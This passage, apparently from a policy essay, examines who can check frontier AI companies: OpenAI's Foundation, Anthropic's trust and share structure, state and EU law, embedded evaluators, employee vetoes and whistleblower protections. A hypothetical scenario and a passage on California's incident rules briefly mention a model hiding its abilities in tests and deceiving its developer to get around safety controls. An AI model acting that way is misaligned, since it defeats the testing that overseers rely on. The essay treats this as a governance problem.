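4. **Power to stop an act.** They can block a release or a training run, as well as advise against it.
5. **Speed.** They can act before the harm happens.
6. **Answerability for error.** Somebody can make them explain a bad decision and impose consequences.

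Some of these criteria conflict. A director nobody can remove is independent but hard to hold to account, and the people who see most of what happens inside a company usually depend on it for their pay. Employees do well on access and speed, and researchers also do well on competence, but employees do badly on independence and accountability. Their power to stop a decision depends on how many of them would actually leave.

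### OpenAI's Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit that controls it the OpenAI Foundation. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) examined the result in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block anything the company does "relating to safety and security". On those matters the company's directors must ignore investors' interests, and on other matters they may put the mission before profit.

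OpenAI accepted many of these rules as undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee it as a charity and could have opposed the restructuring. Under the Delaware undertakings, the committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On paper, this power is stronger than any OpenAI's employees have had, because the committee can use it without making threats.

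The weakness of this arrangement is that the directors mostly supervise themselves. Fried and Reiter found that the Foundation had put all but one of its own directors on the company's board, so a director who approved a release there would have to reconsider it as a member of the Foundation's board. The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee.

The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, and neither investors nor the public can remove them. The attorneys general can sue them for neglecting the charity's purposes or breaking the undertakings, but the undertakings could change. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard for the company to go public at a good price.

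### Anthropic's trust, founders and staff

Anthropic began with a similar worry about investors. As Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained, the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while still earning profits for investors. It became a public benefit corporation and gave a special class of shares to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The structure changed considerably when Anthropic went public in November 2026, and four groups now have different votes:

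- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.
- Seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.
- Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock, but their shares carry no general vote.
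- Employees other than the co-founders receive "Class E" stock. It has no financial value and, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts it, carries a vote "only on certain limited matters".

The seven founders vote their share as a bloc, and any four of them can decide how to cast it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If most of them cannot agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

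Before Anthropic went public, a large enough majority of stockholders could end its Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors the trust had appointed. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Outside investors can no longer use such a switch by themselves, because 49.9% of the vote isn't a majority, but the founders may be able to with the employees' support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the two groups together can overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier reported, consistent with this, that Anthropic planned to give staff stock with "tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues".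 Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, likewise describes the employees' stock as carrying a vote on specified protections.

If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the trust has passed from investors to the company's founders and staff. That protects the trust against shareholders who want more profit, but much less against management, because Dario Amodei is the chief executive and Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, Amodei would be one of seven people deciding whether to challenge the trust. The employees could then settle the matter by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave.

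The trust's powers and expertise are also limited. Popular AI notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they cannot stop a release and can only choose directors who might. One of the five trustee seats is vacant. The other four belong to the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, a business ethics professor, observed that the trust seemed well equipped for foreign policy and economic disruption but less so for the risk of losing control of AI. After Stubbs joined, Mowshowitz still thought it looked like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The trustees appoint new trustees to one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

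| Directors | Who chooses and removes them | Who can sue them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's own directors | A fellow director or an attorney general |
| OpenAI's company board | The Foundation | Shareholders with 2% of the stock |
| Anthropic, four seats | The trust | Shareholders with $2 million of stock |
| Anthropic, three seats | The general shareholder vote, which the founders control | Shareholders with $2 million of stock |

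The last column concerns lawsuits over how directors balance profit against their other duties. The thresholds differ because, under Delaware law, a $2 million holding is enough only at companies listed on a stock exchange. At OpenAI's August 2026 valuation, 2% of the stock would be worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic, any employee with $2 million in shares, not counting options, could qualify, and outside estimates suggest that thousands have that much or soon will. Going public therefore gave many of Anthropic's staff standing to sue the board. They would probably lose, but a lawsuit, unlike a staff letter, can force a company to produce documents and explain itself to a judge.

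### Guardians who defeat their own mission

Fried and Reiter describe the people who control these companies as "self-appointed mission guardians". Investors did not choose them, and they may put a public mission before investors' profits. Critics usually say they will do too little to protect the mission, because founders, investors and employees with equity all press them to give way, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much.

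Fried and Reiter compare a mission's guardians with ordinary directors. Directors have a measurable target in profit, and shareholders can replace those who keep missing it. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for guardians to be rewarded for achieving it, and investors cannot remove guardians who misjudge it. The guardians may therefore act drastically, in a way that costs investors a great deal and also sets back the mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble".

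Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract because they thought selling ice cream in Israel was inconsistent with its mission. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. The decision had the opposite of its intended effect. In 2022, before the contract ran out, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel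 and the territories Israel controls.

Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit, which made the board's chair and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023, because the crisis nearly wiped out the investors and left Altman in charge. They count Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati among the most safety-minded researchers, and both later founded competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it".

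The argument usefully counters the assumption that mission guardians can only be too timid, but there is little evidence for it. Fried and Reiter found just three companies of this kind, and only two had a crisis. They acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The size of the harm to Unilever is uncertain too. Gioino reports that its market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. But the boycott did not cause all of the fall, since Unilever had other troubles in that period. In January 2022 it failed to buy GSK's consumer health business, an attempt that its own investors disliked.

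The new owner eventually removed Ben & Jerry's directors, so one might also object that they were accountable after all. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the term limits is still in dispute, and that everyone involved had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years while the damage was being done. That is a fair answer about the harm to investors, but it is less convincing about the mission. The directors failed when Unilever found a way around them, so someone who shared their aims could conclude that the directors needed more power.

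OpenAI's case has the same ambiguity. Fried and Reiter class its board as "fully insulated", but it was insulated only from investors. Employees could still make the company worthless by leaving, a power investors lacked, and they forced the board to give in. It is also hard to say that the directors made OpenAI less safe, because nobody knows what the company would have done if they had never acted or if they had won. The committee that can now halt a release took its present form after the crisis, though that doesn't mean the crisis was a good way to get such a committee.

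When employees overrule a mission guardian, neither side can easily claim to be defending accountability. Nobody outside OpenAI had chosen the directors its staff defeated. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals", a description that fits the 747 signatories almost as well. The directors had a legal duty to the charity's purposes and the signatories did not, but the signatories stood to lose more if OpenAI collapsed. Neither group had to answer to the public for the outcome.

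Fried and Reiter also argue that if only one or two companies have a check, less careful rivals will take up whatever opportunities those companies abandon. This problem applies to employees as much as to guardians, and only a rule that covers every company avoids it.

### What the law requires before a release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

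The act does not require Californian officials to approve models, and does not let them order a company to hold one back. It also defines incidents narrowly. If a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, the developer may have to report it, but not if this happens in a test designed to reveal such behaviour. A safety team could therefore see a worrying test result of this kind before a release without the state being told.

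New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill that the legislature originally passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped this ban, the only provision that resembled a veto, from the final version.

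The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion.

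The European Commission can stop a model only within the EU, and this power works better after a release than before one. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch. Those that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, normally send the Commission a safety report on a new model by the day of release. If the report arrives that day, officials would probably not have time to finish reading it before customers began using the model.

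The safety accord that OpenAI signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives officials no legal power to block a release. The federal government can still pressure a company in other ways, as it did when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But it did that because Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions, which is a poor precedent for using such pressure to make models safer.

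Regulators depend less on company profits than employees do, although governments want tax revenue, military advantage and a lead over China. Regulators are also more accountable, because courts can overturn their decisions, legislatures can question them, and voters can replace the politicians above them. Their main weaknesses are limited information and slow action, and in the United States they also lack the power to stop a release.

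### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators address the information problem. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay.

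Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits what METR's staff can see, but bank examiners report to an authority that can restrict the bank's business. METR reports to the company and the public, and neither its staff nor its readers can order anyone to stop.

Evaluators don't own shares that lose value when they recommend a delay, and they can be as expert as the company's own researchers. But they depend on the company for access. An evaluator who publishes a damaging report may worry that the company won't renew the arrangement, and a company that controls the scope of the evaluation can exclude awkward subjects. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will keep its embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

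The harm from redaction depends on what the company removes. Removing the details of a security flaw protects the public, but removing the test score on which the conclusion depends would leave readers unable to judge it. An evaluator can reduce this danger by stating how much the company cut and whether the cuts changed the report's meaning.

### A release due in a week

Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model in a week. Three safety researchers find that the model sometimes conceals its abilities during tests, and that without its safeguards it could help an attacker break into hospital networks. They want another month of testing, but their managers think the existing filters are good enough.

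The researchers' colleagues will probably know by Tuesday. On-site evaluators could find out the same day if the test falls within their scope, or later if somebody tells them. The directors will find out when an executive tells them or when the researchers bypass the executive. Regulators may not find out at all, because under California's law, behaviour that a test was designed to find is not an incident, and the company doesn't have to publish its risk assessment until the release. The researchers could contact officials themselves if they know whom to call and are willing to risk their jobs.

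OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release that week if it had heard about the problem and believed the researchers over their managers. Anthropic's trust cannot order a halt, but the directors it elected could tell the chief executive to wait. If those directors refused, the trust could replace them, but it would have little chance of finding new directors, briefing them and getting a decision before Monday. Companies such as Meta and Google have only an ordinary board, chosen by shareholders, which can also tell the chief executive to wait.

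The European Commission could start asking questions and might restrict the model in Europe weeks later. California could seek a fine if the company broke its own published framework. METR could tell the company's leaders that it agreed with the researchers, and could say so publicly once the company had checked the report for secrets.

The three researchers cannot stop the release by threatening to quit unless the company badly needs them. They could refuse to sign off on the tests, which would delay the release if the company's procedures required their signature. They might persuade fifty colleagues to join them, but a letter asking for a costly delay over a technical finding would gather signatures much more slowly than the OpenAI letter of 2023 did.

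Who pays for a mistake depends on which mistake it is. Say the month's delay would cost the company $500 million, and an attack on the hospitals would do $50 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay a tenth. Then:

- The delay is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than $500 million ÷ $50 billion = 1 percentage point.
- It is worthwhile for the company only if it lowers the chance by more than $500 million ÷ $5 billion = 10 percentage points.

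If the true figure is 4 points, a company that cares only about money will release the model, and everyone else will bear most of the expected loss. A $1 million fine from California would barely change the calculation, since it is only 0.2% of the cost of waiting. A $1.8 billion fine from the European Commission could change it, if the company thought the fine was likely.

If the researchers are wrong, the delay costs the company $500 million and leaves hospitals without a model that might have helped them find and repair their own security flaws. The people who called for the delay would bear little of this harm. The researchers might lose some share value and credibility. METR might lose influence, and OpenAI's committee would face only embarrassment unless an attorney general thought it had neglected its duties. Under checks on AI companies, the people who decide tend not to be the ones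 who bear the consequences. Employees are a partial exception because they own shares, but owning shares also makes them less independent.

### How employees strengthen or disable the other checks

In the imagined case, every check depends on whether the three researchers speak up. If they don't, the committee has no reason to meet, METR may look at the wrong tests, and the Commission receives a report that omits the problem. The most valuable thing employees can contribute is information, and they can provide it without overruling anyone.

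Employees can also enforce a decision that someone else has the authority to make. If OpenAI's committee orders a halt and the chief executive presses ahead, engineers who refuse to launch the model are defending the company's own rules, so they don't need to show that they have a better right to decide than the board. The threat is the same as in 2023, but they would be using it to support formal authority. This is the easiest kind of employee pressure to justify, and it could matter a great deal, because a committee of part-time directors cannot physically stop a release alone.

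Employees could also undermine the committee. If it ordered a halt and 95% of the staff threatened to leave for a rival, the committee would keep its legal powers, but the company could be left unable to do much. The undertakings to the attorneys general bind OpenAI, but they cannot make anybody work there. A guardian who expects such a revolt may decide not to act, so employees can weaken this check without writing a letter. The best protection is probably for guardians to explain their reasons early and publicly, which OpenAI's old board failed to do.

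At Anthropic, staff may be able to disable the trust by voting with the founders. This is more orderly than a mass resignation because the rules are known in advance, but the trust's opponents could still win with the votes of people whose shares might rise in value as a result.

Employees have much less power over regulators than over boards. Researchers can escape a board's decision by changing employers, but a law that covers every leading company still applies when they move from one to another. They could move to a country with weaker rules or lobby to change the law, but both take longer than joining a nearby company. Regulation is therefore the hardest of these checks for employees to disable, but regulators currently have the least power to act before a release.

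Evaluators depend more on employees' cooperation. They can read documents and run tests, but a researcher who knows the model can save them weeks by telling them where to look. Employees who resent evaluators, or who fear dismissal for talking to them, can make an evaluation much less useful by answering only the questions they are asked. After OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in October 2026, some of its staff had a reason to be careful about talking to evaluators.

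| | Employees | Boards and mission bodies | Regulators | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from profit | Weak, because most own shares | Strong for Anthropic's trustees, mixed for directors | Fairly strong | Fairly strong, but they need the company's permission |
| Access to information | Best | Depends on executives and staff | Weak before a release | Good within the agreed scope |
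| Competence | High among researchers | Varies | Varies, and thinner than in the companies | High |
| Power to stop a release | Only if enough key people refuse to work | Strong at OpenAI, indirect for Anthropic's trust | Some in the EU, almost none in the US | None |
| Speed | Days | Days, once they know | Weeks or months | Days to warn the company, longer to publish |
| Answerability for error | Very weak | Weak for those who choose their own successors | Strongest | Mainly reputation |
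| How employees can back it up | | Report problems and refuse to defy a halt | Supply evidence | Explain what to test |
| How employees can disable it | | Threaten to leave, or vote with Anthropic's founders | Lobby or stay silent | Withhold help |

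## Ways to make employee power formal and answerable

Much of the trouble with an employee veto comes from its lack of rules. Nobody knows beforehand how many signatures are enough or what employees may demand, and there is nobody to appeal to afterwards. A company or a legislature could replace the informal threat with defined rights that specify who votes, on what, by what majority, and who can override the result. Each way of doing this has its own drawbacks.

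### Employees on the board

Germany has the best-studied system, called codetermination. Employees elect part of a company's supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) explains that companies with 500 to 2,000 employees must give them a third of the seats. In larger companies employees get half, but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has a tie-breaking vote. The shareholders' side can therefore win any vote if its members vote together.

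In Germany, staff in any workplace with at least five employees may also elect a works council, and about 40% of workers have one. Managers need the council's agreement on matters such as working hours, leave, staff monitoring and dismissal procedures. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council at OpenAI might have secured a clearer procedure before the company dismissed three safety staff in October 2026, but it could not have blocked the release of a model.

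*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) found that employee directors did not reduce investment in German companies. It compared two groups created by a change in the law. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep a third of their board seats for employees, while those founded later did not unless they grew past 500 employees. Companies with employee directors had 40% to 50% more capital in the long run. Employee directors had no detectable effect on wages, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 4%. In 1979, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted that workers with board seats would consume the firm's assets and that investors would stop funding it.

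Results elsewhere are also modest. After Finland introduced employee representation in 1991, wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. Jäger and Schoefer studied ten large reforms in Europe and found no significant effect on wage growth or national income per head, though the country-level estimates are imprecise.

Three reasons may explain why employee directors change so little. The other directors can outvote them, many European workplaces already consult staff informally, and unions and labour laws already deal with many of the problems that employee directors might otherwise solve. The second reason probably also applies to AI companies, where researchers get much of what they want through argument. The third doesn't apply in the United States, so the German results may not carry over, although a study of French companies found similar effects amid more hostile labour relations.

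None of this research measured whether employee directors make products safer for outsiders. At an AI company, they might even weaken an existing check. German rules would require Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees, to let staff elect half its board. The financially independent Long-Term Benefit Trust could then no longer choose a majority, and voters with most of their wealth in Anthropic's shares would fill the seats it lost.

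The Finnish results favour a softer design. Finnish companies and their staff negotiate the form of representation, which usually involves sharing information rather than redistributing votes. Jäger and Schoefer think arrangements close to "pure voice" can raise productivity without shifting much bargaining power.

### A second chamber

In *Democratizing the Corporation*, Isabelle Ferreras (2023) wants to go much further than German codetermination. She adopts a German legal scholar's description of it as "false parity", because the chair has a casting vote. She proposes that investors elect one chamber and workers another. Top managers would need a majority in each chamber to take office and to get any major decision approved, and neither chamber could override the other.

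Each worker would have one vote, however many shares they own. Ferreras would include contractors and outsourced workers who depend mainly on the company, so people who label an AI company's training data through an outside firm might vote alongside its researchers. Managers would normally write the proposals, and the chambers would accept or reject them, which would make the employee veto a legal right.

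Two chambers with equal power may deadlock, a risk that *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* also identifies. Ferreras replies that both sides need the firm to keep operating, unlike members of the US Congress, who are paid even when the government doesn't function. That answer is reasonable for most businesses, but if the chambers of an AI company deadlocked over slowing down, training would continue, because an added veto tends to protect the status quo, as Tsebelis showed. The shared need to keep the business going would also push both chambers toward continuing.

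The proposal also assumes that investors and workers want different things, but many workers at AI companies are large shareholders too. If most members of both chambers want the share price to rise, the second chamber adds little protection against decisions made for profit.

Hussain (2020), in *Firms as Political Entities*, a review of an earlier book by Ferreras, questions whether workers and investors should each have a veto over everything. If the workers' chamber voted to pay women the same as men for similar work, investors could then block the change just because it lowers their returns. Hussain suggests letting workers prevail on some questions of workplace justice and investors on matters such as pricing.

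Neither workers nor investors have an obvious claim to decide how much danger the public should bear. Ferreras leaves the protection of outsiders mainly to regulation, but also expects workers to speak up for customers and neighbours, whom they know better than investors do. That is plausible for a chemical plant but less so for an AI company, because the people its models harm could live anywhere and its developers may never meet them.

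### The cost of agreeing

Any design that gives the whole staff a vote also needs a way to handle their disagreements. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that collective decisions work better when the people making them have similar interests. Investors mostly want a higher return. Lawyers who own a firm together can usually agree on how to run it because they do similar work. Where jobs differ more, people spend longer bargaining, and a majority may choose policies that benefit itself at the others' expense. AI companies are closer to this second case because they employ a mix of researchers, salespeople and office staff.

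Sometimes a vote cannot even identify what the staff want. Suppose three equal groups of employees rank three plans for a new model:

- Salespeople prefer a full release, then a release to the military only, then a delay.
- Security engineers prefer a military release, then a delay, then a full release.
- Researchers who oppose weapons work prefer a delay, then a full release, then a military release.

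Two-thirds of the staff prefer a full release to a military one, two-thirds prefer a military release to a delay, and two-thirds prefer a delay to a full release. Whatever the company does, two-thirds would prefer another option, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. A single yes-or-no question avoids this cycle but gives a lot of power to whoever writes the question.

Ferreras accepts that workers' interests vary more than investors' and wants unions to broker compromises, much as parties do in a parliament. Few AI researchers belong to a union, so an AI company would first have to set up a way to broker these compromises. It may be easier to give employees rights over fewer questions.

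### Rights limited to safety

The smallest change would be to let staff elect one director. Massachusetts has allowed companies to do this since 1919. One director out of seven could tell the board whether the executives' account of a safety test matched what staff had seen, but could not block a decision. In November 2023, such a director could also have warned OpenAI's board how employees would react to Altman's dismissal.

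An elected director would have divided loyalties, however. Ilya Sutskever, an employee as well as a director, changed sides after colleagues pressed him all weekend. A director who needed their votes would probably have found it even harder to resist.

A company could instead let its staff vote directly, by secret ballot, on a short list of safety questions. Two-thirds of all employees might be able to suspend a release for a month, after which the board could proceed if it published its reasons. Employees could not use the ballot to force a release. These limits fit the argument from expertise, which supports only a temporary halt. Secrecy would protect voters from their managers and colleagues.

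Employees have to know what they are voting on, but telling 5,000 of them exactly how a model gets around its safeguards would itself be a security risk. The company could restrict the vote to technical staff, but then managers could influence the result by deciding whose job counts as technical. Someone outside management would also have to decide which questions concern safety.

Two-thirds is also a very high threshold for a decision that costs employees money. Reaching it at Anthropic would have taken nearly seven times as many people as signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development. A lower threshold could trigger a milder requirement. For example, directors could be required to answer in writing once 5% of employees had asked the same question.

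### Letting safety staff stop a release

A ballot is slow, and most voters would have to rely on what safety researchers told them. The company could give those researchers authority to stop the release themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, made an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for recommending safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the group advised company leadership on whether a model was safe enough to deploy.

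Several people had already asked for more than the power to advise. The forum post *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* proposed letting the group's chair and the head of the team that tests for dangerous capabilities block both development and deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, wanted any risky step to require approval from all four bodies in the process. He also wanted each body to have an emergency button that would halt work at once. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Its engineers could advise against the launch but not stop it.

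One objection is that adding a veto to a job changes who applies and whom managers appoint. A chief executive might hire a brilliant pessimist as an adviser but prefer someone more accommodating for a job with the power to stop a product. Suppose the pessimist notices 80% of serious problems and persuades managers to act on half of those, which stops 40% of the total. The more accommodating person, with a veto, notices only 30% but stops them all. The company is safer with the adviser in this case, but the veto would be better if the adviser persuaded managers less than 37.5% of the time.

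The objection is strongest when the chief executive makes the appointment. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive then controlled who sat on the Safety Advisory Group, while the board depended on that group for information it needed to oversee the chief executive. Caputo proposed treating safety teams like independent government agencies. The board would have to approve appointments, managers could not freely remove members, and a separate fund would pay for the work so that salaries did not depend on the company's growth. The model was the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms.

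That model has since lost some of its legal standing. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire a federal trade commissioner despite a law limiting such removals, according to Lawfare. A private company can still protect its staff by contract. But a company that adopts such protections voluntarily can usually drop them later, as Google did with its weapons pledge.

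Caputo accepts that the protections would slow decisions and take money from other work. They would also make it harder to remove someone who stopped releases for bad reasons. Time limits and review by people who understand the evidence would help. Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the law require AI startups to have a board committee of three independent directors who are experts in AI safety. Such a committee could hear a case within days, then confirm the halt or lift it with written reasons.

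| Design | Who decides | On what | Majority needed | Who can override | New fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German board seats | Directors elected by staff and shareholders | Board decisions | More than half, with a casting vote for the chair | Shareholders' directors, if united | Could displace independent mission guardians |
| Works council | Council elected by staff | Workplace rules | More than half the council | Conciliation committee | Can delay justified discipline |
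| Two chambers | Workers' and investors' representatives | All major decisions | More than half of each chamber | Nobody | Deadlock favours the status quo |
| One employee director | Whole board | Board decisions | More than half the board | Other directors | Divided loyalty |
| Safety ballot | All staff, in secret | Suspending a release | Two-thirds of staff | Board, after a month and with reasons | Spreads dangerous information |
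| Stop authority | Named safety staff | Suspending a release | One person is enough | Expert board committee | Managers may prefer compliant candidates |

### Evidence from coal mines

American coal miners have long had this kind of power to stop work. A contract between the United Mine Workers and a group of coal companies lets the union's safety committee at each mine close dangerous sections in extreme cases. Committee members also inspect the mine themselves and accompany government inspectors.

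*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as size, age, productivity and past injuries. Union mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. But they reported more minor injuries, probably because miners with union backing were more willing to report them.

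It is hard to say how much of this came from the power to close a section, because unions also train miners and press for inspections. Morantz could not rule out other differences between the mines, such as miners' experience or mine profits. The gap in deaths was no longer statistically significant in the last six years of the period. Studies of the 1970s had mostly found either no benefit or more reported injuries at union mines. A union official told Morantz that a strong safety culture can take a generation to build, so an AI company shouldn't expect a new stop rule to work immediately.

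Miners who close a section are protecting their own lives, but when the harm falls on outsiders, giving employees more power can make it worse. A Florida court ruling in 2003 gave sheriffs' deputies the right to bargain collectively. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2022) compared them with officers in police departments, which the ruling did not affect. According to ProMarket, a working paper on the change found that violent incidents increased by 40%. Police contracts often give officers extra procedural rights when they face discipline, which may explain the rise.

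AI employees share some of the dangers their companies could create, but not all of them. They would die in a catastrophe that killed all of humanity, but most of them would be unharmed if criminals used a model to attack a hospital, and their shares might have gained from the model's early release. The mining evidence is therefore most relevant to dangers that employees share. The Florida result is a warning for companies that protect safety staff from dismissal, because the same protection could shelter an employee who had put the public at risk.

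### Telling others instead of deciding for them

Disclosure is easier to justify than a veto because somebody with formal authority still makes the decision. A miner can report a cracked roof to an inspector without having the power to close the mine. A mistaken warning also usually does less harm than a mistaken veto, since the recipient can check it first and question the person who gave it. Disclosure can still do damage, for example by revealing how to defeat a model's safeguards, so it matters whom the employee tells.

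American law protects such warnings unevenly. Ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking, but the employees who asked for a "right to warn" in 2024 feared risks that were not yet illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Protection can also depend on whom workers tell. *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) criticises US law for punishing workers who take a concern to the wrong audience.

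California's AI transparency law protects warnings about catastrophic risks even when nobody has broken a law. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group it protects. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may have only the ordinary law to rely on. It protects warnings made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect warnings made to private evaluators such as METR, although a researcher may well speak to them more often than to any official.

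New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). This makes it easier for workers to reach an official, but the invitation itself does not protect their jobs. If only three people knew about a failed test, the company might guess who reported it, even if the report was anonymous.

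The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect employees who report security vulnerabilities or violations involving AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in mid-October.

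Even under a broad law, employees would have trouble proving retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. A law could help by requiring the company to prove it would have fired the employee anyway, once the employee shows that a warning contributed to the dismissal. American law already does this for people who report securities fraud.

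### Reducing the influence of shares

Protecting employees who speak up doesn't remove their financial interest in the outcome. A director with a conflict of interest can leave the room while the others vote, but that won't work for a staff ballot at a company where nearly everybody owns shares.

The company can at least keep share sales out of disputes like the one that put OpenAI's tender offer in doubt. It could decide months ahead who may sell and when, and have an outside administrator run the sale. No executive could then promise a sale to loyal employees or withhold one from critics. At a listed company such as Anthropic, employees could schedule automatic sales, as many American executives do.

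This would not protect the share price, because no investor in November 2023 would willingly have paid the old price for shares in a company about to lose its staff. Employees would still have had a reason to want the crisis over quickly, but managers would have had less control over when employees got their money.

Disclosure would help outsiders judge what employees ask for. People who sign an open letter could state their job and the approximate value of their shares. After a secret ballot, the administrator could publish totals for broad groups. Suppose 80% of employees with less than $1 million in shares voted to delay a model, but only 20% of those with more than $10 million did. The public would learn much more from that breakdown than from a single percentage. It would not prove that money had decided the vote, because the wealthier group would probably include more senior people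 with different information. The administrator would have to combine very small groups, so that colleagues couldn't work out how someone had voted.

### A ballot in November 2023

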